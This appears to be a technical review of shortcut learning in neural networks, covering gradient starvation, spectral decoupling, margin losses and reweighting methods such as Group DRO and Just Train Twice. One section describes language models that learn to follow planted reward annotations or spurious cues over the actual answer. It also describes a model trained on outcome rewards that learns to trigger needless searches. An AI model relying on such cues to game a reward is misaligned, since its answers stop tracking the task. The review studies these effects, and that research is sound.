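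Experiments with deep networks partly support the theory. On CIFAR-10 images with two random bits, widening the network raised class accuracy from 86.7% to 97.7%. The wider network had a larger embedding, as the theory requires, but was also larger overall, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of embedding size. Also, no one has proven that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest parameters.

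Xue and colleagues also observed a network losing a feature it had already learned. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a contrastive loss that used labels for 20 broad classes, and measured how accurately its embeddings separated the 100 narrower ones. This accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes kept rising. Starvation would slow the learning of the narrow distinctions but would not erase them. The researchers conjecture that a late drift toward smaller parameters did.

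Suppression may also affect models that learn from images paired with text. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, gives very similar embeddings to some images with different meanings, and *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) relates this to suppression. The similarity shows that information is missing, but not that an easier feature displaced it.

### Annotations that mark the right answer

Researchers can add an easy cue to a task that a language model already knows how to do. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Every training answer was correct. The right option had the note "Reward: 5" beside it and the others had "Reward: 0", so a model could pick the right option by either answering the question or following the note.

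When the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions. Models fine-tuned on the same questions without notes chose it on 12% to 16% in the main comparison. Training notes that used the neutral word "Temperature" or the invented word "Florp" worked just as well. With the notes removed, the models still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly. This is consistent with the models having learned the core feature but relying more on the notes when they were present. A test without notes would not have revealed this reliance.

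Jia and Wu turned GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into multiple-choice questions and varied how often the cue marked the correct option. Here, training with the cue did reduce the models' accuracy without it. The table gives accuracy with the cue removed, averaged over three training runs.

| Cue is right for | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.8% | 80.8% | 68.9% |
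| 95% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| 98% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.0% |

In single runs, accuracy was 81% to 87% when the cue was right half the time and 32% to 41% when it was always right. Gradient starvation predicts this drop in accuracy as the cue becomes more reliable.

Other explanations are possible. The test required a short answer in a fixed format, and before fine-tuning the models produced a readable answer less than half the time. A perfect cue might therefore have kept them from learning to answer mathematics questions in that format, or fine-tuning might have damaged an existing ability. The two tasks also differed in the form of the cue and the training settings. Jia and Wu give no causal explanation for the loss, and present simplicity bias as a hypothesis because they did not measure how complex the two rules are.

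Fine-tuning may not have created all of the dependence, since one of their control models, a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on Alpaca (a general instruction dataset without reward notes), followed the misleading note on 59.7% of questions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) similarly found that a base language model began to give up correct answers when the prompt hinted at a wrong one, after fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. Eight attention heads accounted for most of these changes in three of the five models tested, and the paper proposes that fine-tuning activates a mechanism already present from pretraining.

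On this view, following a hint is easy because the model can already do it, just as recognizing birds is easy for a network pretrained on photographs. That would explain why models learn to follow the notes so quickly, but not the whole effect. Models fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA without notes followed a misleading "Temperature" note on only 2% to 9% of questions, while models trained with the note followed it on 100% or nearly 100%. Training with the note either created the dependence on it or kept fine-tuning from suppressing that dependence.

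### Cues in outcome-rewarded training

Reinforcement learning gives a weaker signal than labelled answers, because a reward for the final answer does not identify which step earned it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. In each run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. They then added the cue to new mathematics problems and counted how many more searches the model made.

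| Cue | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tag resembling a web index entry | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| Tag reading "reference" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |
| Instruction on how to mark the final answer | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |

A model can search needlessly and still answer correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web index tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would have missed most of the tag's effect. The instruction on marking the answer lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

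Similar cues on the mathematics problems, such as the header of a code notebook, produced hardly any needless use of Python. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model associates a cue with a tool only if it learns to use that tool successfully. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The cue's meaning mattered too, since putting code-related cues on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. With only two tasks and two tools, however, other differences between searching and coding could also explain the result.

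In this experiment, the model learned to use the cue alongside the harder skill, and its accuracy on DeepMath without the cue stayed close to that of models trained without one. The result therefore shows reliance on an easy cue under outcome rewards but does not support gradient starvation.

### A bound that assumes the shortcut is easier

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory of why outcome rewards favour shortcuts. Let R be the reward, S the shortcut and C the reasoning that leads to the right answer. The theory assumes that, on the training data, C says nothing more about R once S is known. It also assumes that a network needs far fewer examples to learn S than C. The first theorem then states that training is biased toward a representation Z that depends only on the shortcut, for which

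I(Z; C | S) = 0

The expression on the left measures how much Z reveals about C beyond what S reveals. It is zero for any Z computed from S alone, so the equation adds nothing to the claim that the network uses only the shortcut. That claim rests on the assumptions that the shortcut is easier and that gradient descent favors easier features. The proof does not follow gradient descent step by step, and according to the paper's limitations section, the conclusion may fail if the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is comparatively simple.

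The second theorem gives a lower bound on the average loss under new conditions,

loss ≥ (1 − η) · δ

where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works and δ is the smallest loss on the others. If the shortcut fails on 30% of problem types and costs at least 0.5 there, the average loss is at least 0.15. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, from which the paper concludes that more data of the same kind will not help. But the derivation starts from a model that answers by the shortcut alone, so it already excludes the possibility that more data would change which feature the model uses. For a shortcut with exceptions, the compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts exactly such a change.

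The test with changed arithmetic rules does not fill this gap, because the researchers did not vary how predictive or how hard to learn the two rules were in training. It does show that trained models fall back on a familiar rule. The researchers also report that the drop in accuracy widened from 30 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 36 for the 7-billion one, and they read this as a sign that scale does not help. But the larger model solved more of the rewritten problems, 43.6% against 38.1%, and the drop widened only because accuracy on the original problems rose more.

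### When ignoring weaker features helps

Neglecting features can help a network generalize. Large networks can fit even random labels, and many researchers have credited simplicity bias for their good performance on new data. Shah and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both cite this work before discussing the harms. The benefit is easiest to see when there are many weak features and little data, because a network that uses them all will partly fit chance patterns in the training set.

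Suppose a cue is right for 95% of examples, and there are also 1,000 independent weak features, each right for only 50.8%. Every feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on y · 1.645 for the cue and on y · 0.02 for a weak feature. A simple linear classifier weights each feature by its average product with the label in the training set, which is also the direction of the first gradient step from zero. With n training examples, its accuracy on new data is approximately

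Φ[(1.645² + 1,000 · 0.02²) / √(1.645² + 1,000 · 0.02² + 1,000/n)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 1,000/n comes from errors in the estimated weights. If the cue is missing at test time, both terms with 1.645² drop out. The table compares this classifier with one that uses the cue alone.

| Training examples | All features, cue present | All features, cue missing |
|---|---|---|
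| 100 | 80% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 71% |
| Cue alone, any number | 95% | 50% |

With 100 examples, ignoring the weak features raises accuracy from 80% to 95% when the cue is present. With 10,000 examples, ignoring them lowers accuracy by about one percentage point when the cue is present and by 21 points when it is missing. A bias toward the easiest feature is most useful when data are scarce and the cue will keep working.

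Ignoring a feature is harder to justify when there is more data or the feature is more reliable, as the accuracy lost in the slab experiment with a noisy linear cue illustrates. A preference for simple rules also protects networks when the core feature is the easier one. With the watermarked digits of Marty and colleagues, for example, networks with a weaker preference would have turned to the unreliable cue sooner.

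## Changing the loss, the optimiser or the activation function

If a network neglects the core feature because the easy cue has already made it confident, limiting its confidence should help. *Gradient Starvation* proposes to do this with spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large parameters with a penalty on large logits. The loss becomes

Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) · f(xᵢ)²]

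where mᵢ is the margin of training example i, f(xᵢ) is its logit and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### How the penalty separates the examples

In the kernel regime with weight decay, the dual variables qᵢ, which are the examples' weights in the gradient at the optimum, satisfy

log((1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ) = (1/λ) · (Kᵢ₁ · q₁ + Kᵢ₂ · q₂ + …)

The left side is the margin mᵢ. The number Kᵢₖ is the inner product of the logit gradients of examples i and k, multiplied by both labels. If the two examples share a strong feature, Kᵢₖ is large, and fitting one also raises the margin of the other. A strong feature can reduce the signal for a weak one through this coupling.

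As a matrix, K equals U · S² · Uᵀ, where S contains the strengths of the features. When Pezeshki and colleagues repeated the derivation with the penalty on logits, a factor S⁻² appeared next to S² and cancelled it. This leaves U · Uᵀ, which is the identity matrix if the model can set the margin of every training example independently. The equation then becomes

log((1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ) = qᵢ/λ

and no longer involves the other examples or the strengths of the features.

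The same result follows from the loss. The label is +1 or −1, so the squared logit equals the squared margin, and each term of the loss depends on a single margin m. Every term is lowest where m · (1 + exp(m)) = 1/λ.

| Penalty strength λ | Best margin | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 96.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 83.7% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 59.9% |

Replacing weight decay with a logit penalty removes starvation in the formal sense. In the small experiment with two features, a penalty of strength 0.1 keeps the response to the second feature at 0.33 however strong the first one is.

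The cancellation fails when the model cannot set the margins independently. In the linear model with two perfect features, all examples have the same margin. The penalty stops this margin at a fixed value, but each gradient step still moves the cue's parameter ten times as far as the core feature's, so the core feature's share of the margin stays at 1/101.

The result also describes only the end of training. During training, a gradient descent step that raises one example's margin still raises the margins of similar examples, so their margins remain coupled.

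### Colour and shape tested separately

A network trained with spectral decoupling still learns the easy cue, but Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the method limits the network's confidence in that cue, so that other features can outweigh it. To test this on Colored MNIST, they evaluated trained networks on four versions of the test images: grey digits, digits with reversed colours, blank grey images, and blank images with reversed colours.

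On the blank coloured images, networks trained with the standard method and with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%. A network that always follows colour would score about 10%, so both had learned the colour cue. The average entropy of their predictions was 0.00 for standard training and 0.41 for spectral decoupling, where zero means complete certainty. If the entropy is in natural units, 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%. When the images also contained digits, accuracy was 23.9% for standard training and 67.2% for spectral decoupling.

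A network trained by invariant risk minimisation, which compares training sets with different colour correlations, scored 49.6% on the blank coloured images. It had learned to ignore colour, whereas spectral decoupling changed which feature decided the answer when colour and shape disagreed. These comparisons do not show whether the conventionally trained network had learned shape less well or only gave it less weight. Refitting the last layers of both networks would help to determine which.

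### The reported gains and how they depend on tuning

Pezeshki and colleagues report large improvements on three kinds of test.

| Test | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, reversed colours | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| CelebA, average | 94.61% | 91.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially perturbed | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 92.8% | 92.9% |
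| CIFAR-100, adversarially perturbed | 14.3% | 24.9% |

A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the accuracies on perturbed images are upper limits. Still, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images did not fall. Spectral decoupling also produced a curved boundary with a larger input margin on the two crescents. The preference for equal margins can explain this, because a straight boundary lies closer to some points than to others.

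The Colored MNIST result is weaker evidence that spectral decoupling reduces gradient starvation than it first appears. Because a quarter of the labels are flipped, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, and even an ideal classifier for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. The network with spectral decoupling reached only 70.0% training accuracy, 15 points below the 85% that colour alone allows. The penalty raised test accuracy but lowered training accuracy, so it did not recover a neglected feature that predicted the training labels better.

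The theory cannot explain this outcome either. It describes an end point where every training example, including those with wrong labels, has the same positive margin, so training accuracy would be 100%. Pezeshki and colleagues chose every method's settings using the test environment, which probably helped select a network that followed shape. They acknowledge this and present the result only as a sign that the penalty can influence which features a network uses.

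On CelebA, they used a more flexible penalty, (λ/2) · (f(x) − γ)², which pulls logits towards a target γ instead of zero. They tuned λ and γ separately for blond and dark hair, which gave four settings. Only about 15% of the images show blond hair, and this class includes the worst group, blond men. Separate settings can shift the decision threshold so that the network predicts "blond" more often, which can raise accuracy on blond men without reducing the network's reliance on gender. The three-point fall in average accuracy is consistent with such a shift but does not prove it.

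### Equal margins instead of large ones

Puli and colleagues explain the benefit of spectral decoupling differently. A shortcut that is right for some examples and wrong for others produces unequal margins. A loss that is lowest when all margins are equal therefore discourages reliance on such a shortcut, whether or not gradient starvation occurs.

They designed several margin-control losses with this property. One of them, σ-stitch, equals cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u and then rises again:

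loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) if m ≤ u

loss = log(1 + exp(−(2u − m))) if m > u

The table compares it with cross-entropy and spectral decoupling, with both modified losses set to favour a margin of about 2.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | σ-stitch, u = 2 | Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.319 |
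| 5 | 0.007 | 1.313 | 0.757 |

Another loss adds a penalty of λ · log(1 + f(x)²), which grows more slowly than the squared logit. A third, the σ-damped loss, multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies cross-entropy.

For the linear data, the proof that equal margins require the core feature assumes that there are more examples than coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a model can also equalise the margins by memorising noise, so the proof does not cover most real networks. Equal margins also do not require the core feature when the shortcut has no exceptions, because the shortcut alone can then give every example the same margin.

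Even so, the new losses improved the worst-group accuracy of large image and text networks when Puli and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting whether a comment is toxic. Each cell below shows the result of choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data (left), which requires group labels, and by class-balanced accuracy (right), which does not.

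| Training loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| σ-damped | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |

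Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy in all six comparisons. On CelebA, two-stage methods that first look for likely exceptions reached at most 81.1% with group labels and 67.8% without them.

Spectral decoupling's gain on CelebA depends heavily on the baseline. Pezeshki and colleagues reported 83.24% with spectral decoupling and 40.35% with standard training, a gain of about 43 points. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of standard training for the worst group. They reported 81.4% with spectral decoupling and 72.8% with standard training, a gain of about 9 points.

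Each figure from Puli and colleagues is also the average of only two runs. The standard deviation for tuned standard training on CelebA was 9.4 points, so its two runs differed by at least 13 points. This makes the 9-point gain uncertain. The gains of almost ten points on Waterbirds are more convincing, because the standard deviations there were at most 2.4 points.

The losses also used separate settings for each class, so part of their advantage could come from handling the rarer class better. On Waterbirds, they scored well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained by refitting the last layer on balanced data.

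### Whitening and squared error

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) offers a third interpretation of the penalty on logits for linear models. It relates the penalty to whitening, which centres the data, removes correlations between directions and gives every direction the same variance.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1 and contribute equally to the spread of the logits. The first feature's weight is then a tenth as large as the second's, so weight decay penalises it a hundred times less. A penalty on squared logits depends only on the features' contributions, so it penalises both equally. Whitening the data and then applying weight decay has the same effect.

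Holstege and colleagues also provide a theorem for the case Puli and colleagues leave open, in which the coordinates outnumber the examples. They studied a linear classifier on whitened data with a core feature, a shortcut and many noise coordinates. In the limit of large data, with a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the ratio of the core feature's contribution to the shortcut's depends on how widely both features scatter around their class averages, but not on how large the shortcut is. Their formula gives these ratios:

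| Scatter (standard deviation) | Core contribution relative to shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |

In this classifier, every training example has a margin of exactly 1. Only one combination of the training inputs gives every example an equal margin of a given size. Gradient descent from zero with a logit penalty therefore reaches the same classifier up to scale, and so does training on squared error.

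The falling ratios agree with the main objection of Lim and colleagues, that scatter can preserve a preference for the shortcut even when margins stay small. A short calculation shows why the logit penalty did not move the decision boundary in their experiments with squared error:

½(f − y)² + (λ/2)f² = ((1 + λ)/2) · (f − y/(1 + λ))² + constant

The penalty only shrinks the best logits, without changing their signs. With λ = 1, for instance, they are half as large.

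A strong penalty brings the cross-entropy boundary close to the squared-error one, so it can remove only the part of a shortcut bias that is specific to cross-entropy. Squared-error training would be a useful baseline for spectral decoupling, but the comparisons on CelebA and Waterbirds don't include it.

Whitening has worked on some real representations. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and fitted a new linear classifier to its last hidden layer, with and without whitening. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also improved it significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, in which negation words are the shortcut. Whitening equalises variance across directions, so it helps only if the shortcut has an advantage in variance to begin with. Holstege and colleagues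 suggest that negation words may not be simple in the sense of having a large variance.

### Independent tests of spectral decoupling

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested spectral decoupling and six other remedies, using the same architecture for every method on a given dataset. They measured accuracy averaged over groups, which is less demanding than worst-group accuracy.

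| Dataset | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 80.3% | 88.6% |
| Biased MNIST | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| GQA-OOD | 44.8% | 46.9% |

On CelebA, spectral decoupling had the best score of all the methods, although it did not use gender labels in training. The gain on GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs, was small. Both results come from single runs, and the researchers chose the settings using validation accuracy averaged over groups. When they broke down the CelebA results by group, they found that methods gained accuracy on blond hair but lost it on dark hair. They concluded that the methods shifted predictions towards one class without learning the underlying signal.

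Spectral decoupling's failure on Biased MNIST is more informative about starvation. Each image contains a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid, and seven other properties, including background colour, texture and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of training images. No single cue is reliable enough to cause much starvation, but together the cues nearly determine the digit because they fail independently. A network that combined them could become confident without learning digit shapes. Spectral decoupling should help in this situation, but it did not, whereas a method that gives more weight to examples a biased network gets wrong reached 56.6%.

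*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports another independent test, on a simulated dataset with one dominant feature. Averaged over five networks, accuracy was 8.5 points higher with spectral decoupling than with weight decay. But the simpler form of the penalty gave no improvement, and the other form worked only after extensive tuning on the test set.

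Spectral decoupling can therefore help outside the experiments that introduced it, but its benefit is inconsistent and depends on tuning. None of these tests measured whether the networks had learned the core feature better, so even the successes do not show that the penalty reduced starvation.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Adjusting an ordinary training setting, such as the learning rate, can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates made networks more robust to misleading cues and easier to compress across a range of datasets, models and optimisers. Large learning rates produced both benefits together more consistently than other training settings and penalties did.

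They attribute the robustness partly to confident mistakes on exception examples. Suppose large steps make a network rely so heavily on a cue that ordinary examples have a margin of 5 and exceptions a margin of −5. Each exception then has about 150 times the weight of an ordinary example in the gradient. If exceptions make up 5% of the data, they supply 89% of the total weight, compared with half when the network relies on the cue at the margin that minimises the loss. The next steps should therefore favour features that classify the exceptions correctly.

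Puli and colleagues, by contrast, think a large learning rate and strong weight decay work by keeping margins small. Their margin-control losses did well with every combination of the two settings they tried, whereas standard training needed them to be tuned. The two explanations may apply at different stages of training, since a network could first make large errors on exceptions and later settle at small margins. Recording the margins of exceptions throughout training would show whether this happens.

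Weight decay also has limits. It did not improve the representation in experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, and its best setting is hard to find without knowing which examples are exceptions. This difficulty helps to explain why the worst-group accuracy of standard training on CelebA fell from 72.8% to 57.5% when Puli and colleagues selected settings without group labels.

Changing the learning rate or weight decay cannot help in the linear model with two perfect features, because any learning rate moves the two parameters in a ratio of ten to one and weight decay shrinks both by the same factor. Shah and colleagues likewise found no benefit from changing optimisers or weight penalties on slab data without exceptions.

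### Learned activation functions

The remedies so far change how the network trains. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* instead changes its activation function, because earlier work had identified ReLU as a major source of the preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues let an algorithm design a new activation function for each task. They defined each function by its value at about 50 points, typically between −5 and 5, and joined the points with straight lines, so it could be smooth, wavy or jagged.

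The algorithm's inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation function held fixed. The outer loop then adjusts the function to lower the loss on separate validation examples. The algorithm repeats this with different initial weights and data samples to search for a function that works in new training runs.

The benefit depended on the task:

- For image classification, learned functions improved accuracy only slightly. When the search started from ReLU, it found a smooth variant that closely resembled GELU, another common activation function.
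- When networks had to predict the class of an image as a number, learned functions clearly improved accuracy. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, as measured by how much their output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.
- On 16 datasets of tabular data, ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and learned functions closed the gap.
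- On modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a sum, networks with learned functions reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks.

An activation function learned jointly on 22 algorithmic tasks scored 61.5% on average across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, so a learned function can be useful for a family of related tasks. The results on ordinary images give little reason to replace ReLU for such data, at least when the test data resemble the training data.

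A fully connected ReLU network trained on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR relied entirely on the digits. When only the photographs were informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network use them much more. This shows that the architecture affects which feature gradient descent favours, even when the loss and the training images stay the same.

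The learned function did not remove the preference for easy features. Accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a ReLU network trained on images in which only the photographs predicted the label. With enough training, the network came to rely mainly on the digits again, so training had to stop early to keep the benefit. The algorithm also needed validation images in which the photograph predicted the label and the digit did not to find the function, so someone had to know which feature was the shortcut and supply such images.

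## Changing the examples, or training several models

When an easy cue correctly classifies 95% of the training examples, learning the core feature reduces a network's training loss only slightly. Giving more weight to the other 5% increases the loss from relying on the cue. Methods that do this differ mainly in how they find those examples. Other methods keep the examples unchanged and train several models to solve the task in different ways, so that at least one may use the core feature.

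### How much weight the exceptions need

Suppose the cue is right for 95% of examples, the core feature is always right, and each exception counts k times in the loss. To the network, the cue then looks like one that is right with probability

p = 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05k)

The loss formula that Qiu and colleagues use gives the following margins and remaining signal for a network that relies only on the cue. The signal is the average weight of an example in the gradient, with each exception counted k times.

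| Weight of each exception | Apparent reliability of the cue | Best margin from the cue | Signal left for the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 90% | 2.25 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 79% | 1.34 | 0.330 |
| 19 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 16% | −1.66 | 0.268 |

At a weight of 19, the exceptions together count as much as the ordinary examples, so the cue no longer predicts the label and the core feature regains its full signal of 0.5. At a weight of 100, the reversed cue predicts the label and starves the core feature in turn. The best weight therefore depends on how rare the exceptions are, so choosing it requires knowing or estimating their frequency.

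### Group DRO

Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, sets the weights from known groups. It minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In effect, the groups with the highest loss get the most weight, and the weights change as those losses fall. The method needs a group label for every training example, so for Waterbirds someone has to record the background of all 4,795 images. The trained network does not need this information for new images.

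The table gives worst-group test accuracy for standard training and Group DRO under three training regimes.

| Training regime | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every example | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

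In the first row, Group DRO makes no difference on CelebA. Both networks classify nearly all training images correctly in every group, so every group's loss is close to zero and the method has little left to reduce. Extra weight does not help much at this stage either, because an exception that the network has memorised with a margin of 8 has a weight of 0.0003 in the gradient, and multiplying this by 19 gives only 0.006.

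Strong weight decay and early stopping keep the network from fitting every training example. With strong weight decay on CelebA, standard training got only 40.4% of the worst group's training images right, whereas Group DRO got 93.4% right. With early stopping on CelebA, average accuracy was slightly lower for Group DRO (91.8%) than for standard training (94.6%). For BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, with worst-group accuracy rising from 66.0% to 77.7%.

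Small groups remain a problem even then, because a network can still memorise part of them. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by tuning. The addition is 0.13C for a group of 56 images and 0.02C for a group of 3,000, so training gives more weight to the smaller group.

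Balancing the groups is not always the best target. Chou and Hoang found that two-layer Transformers were least likely to learn the true rule when the shortcut carried no information, but they did not test reweighting itself.

### Learning from Failure

Group labels are expensive, and they require someone to have noticed the shortcut. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, avoid labelling the training examples by training two networks at the same time. The first is meant to rely on the easy cue as heavily as possible, so that its mistakes reveal the exceptions. Its loss for an example is

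(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, but one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The examples that the network gets wrong therefore do less to correct it than they would under cross-entropy.

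The second network learns from ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

B/(B + D)

where B is the biased network's loss on the example and D is the second network's loss. An exception with losses of 4 and 1 has a weight of 0.8. An ordinary example with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.09.

The method assumes that the cue is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested the reverse case by swapping the roles of the two features. In their Colored MNIST data, colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, networks trained to name the digit were right 50.3% of the time, while networks trained to name the colour were right 99.97% of the time. The correlation harmed accuracy only when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn.

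The networks also learned the two kinds of example at different times. When the cue was easier, the loss on exceptions rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on the other examples was close to zero.

The table gives accuracy on the test images with unrelated colours. Group DRO used the colour labels during training, and Learning from Failure did not.

| Colour matches the digit in training | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
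|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

Learning from Failure did best in every row. It also beat Group DRO in seven of eight tests on CIFAR-10 photographs where the shortcut was the type of image distortion. But Group DRO did better in a later comparison on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

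### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler two-stage procedure. They train a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes and record the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set. They then train a new network with each example in the error set repeated a fixed number of times. The first stage has to stop early because a network that has memorised the exceptions makes no mistakes on them. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes, and less well when it was much shorter or longer.

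Liu and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. They chose every method's settings using validation data with group labels, and the table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
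| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed about three-quarters of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. Part of the gain may come from balancing the classes rather than finding exceptions. On CivilComments, balancing the two labels did about as well as Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the error set also contained many waterbirds on water, which belong to the rarer class but are not exceptions. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

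The particular images in the error set hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, accuracy was still 86%. The method therefore works because of the mix of groups in the error set, even though only 19% of the set came from the worst group.

The error set must also stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues updated it with the second network's own mistakes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 passes and 88.6% with updates every 50 passes. A likely reason is that an exception loses its extra weight once the network gets it right, and the network can then go back to relying on the cue.

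The gains disappeared without group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and Learning from Failure had 44.1% and 24.4%. All four figures are below those of standard training in the table, though standard training had the advantage of being tuned with group labels. In Puli and colleagues' comparison, where neither method used group labels, Just Train Twice also fell below standard training on CelebA.

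When the cue is usually right, upweighting the exceptions makes the network less accurate on the ordinary examples. These dominate the average, so tuning for average accuracy favours settings that undo the upweighting. A small labelled validation set can prevent this. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation images (119), but fell to 76.0% with half that number.

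### Grouping examples by early outputs

Waiting for a network to make its mistakes leaves open when to stop. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that exceptions stand out in the first few passes. Their theory covers a wide two-layer network trained on squared error, in which every input is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut and noise. Early in training such a network is almost linear, and each feature's contribution to its output grows in proportion to

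(size of the feature)² × (its link with the label) × (training time)

The link between a class and its core feature is the share of all examples that belong to the class. The link between a class and a shortcut is the share of all examples that have the shortcut and belong to the class, minus the share that have the shortcut and belong to the other class.

Suppose two classes are equally common, the core feature has size 1, and the shortcut has size 2 and is right for 95% of each class. The core feature contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the output per unit of time, and the shortcut contributes 4 × (0.475 − 0.025) = 1.8. After one unit of time, an ordinary example of the positive class has an output of 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. An exception in that class, where the shortcut points the other way, has an output of 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. The two kinds of example separate even though the network has started to learn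 both features.

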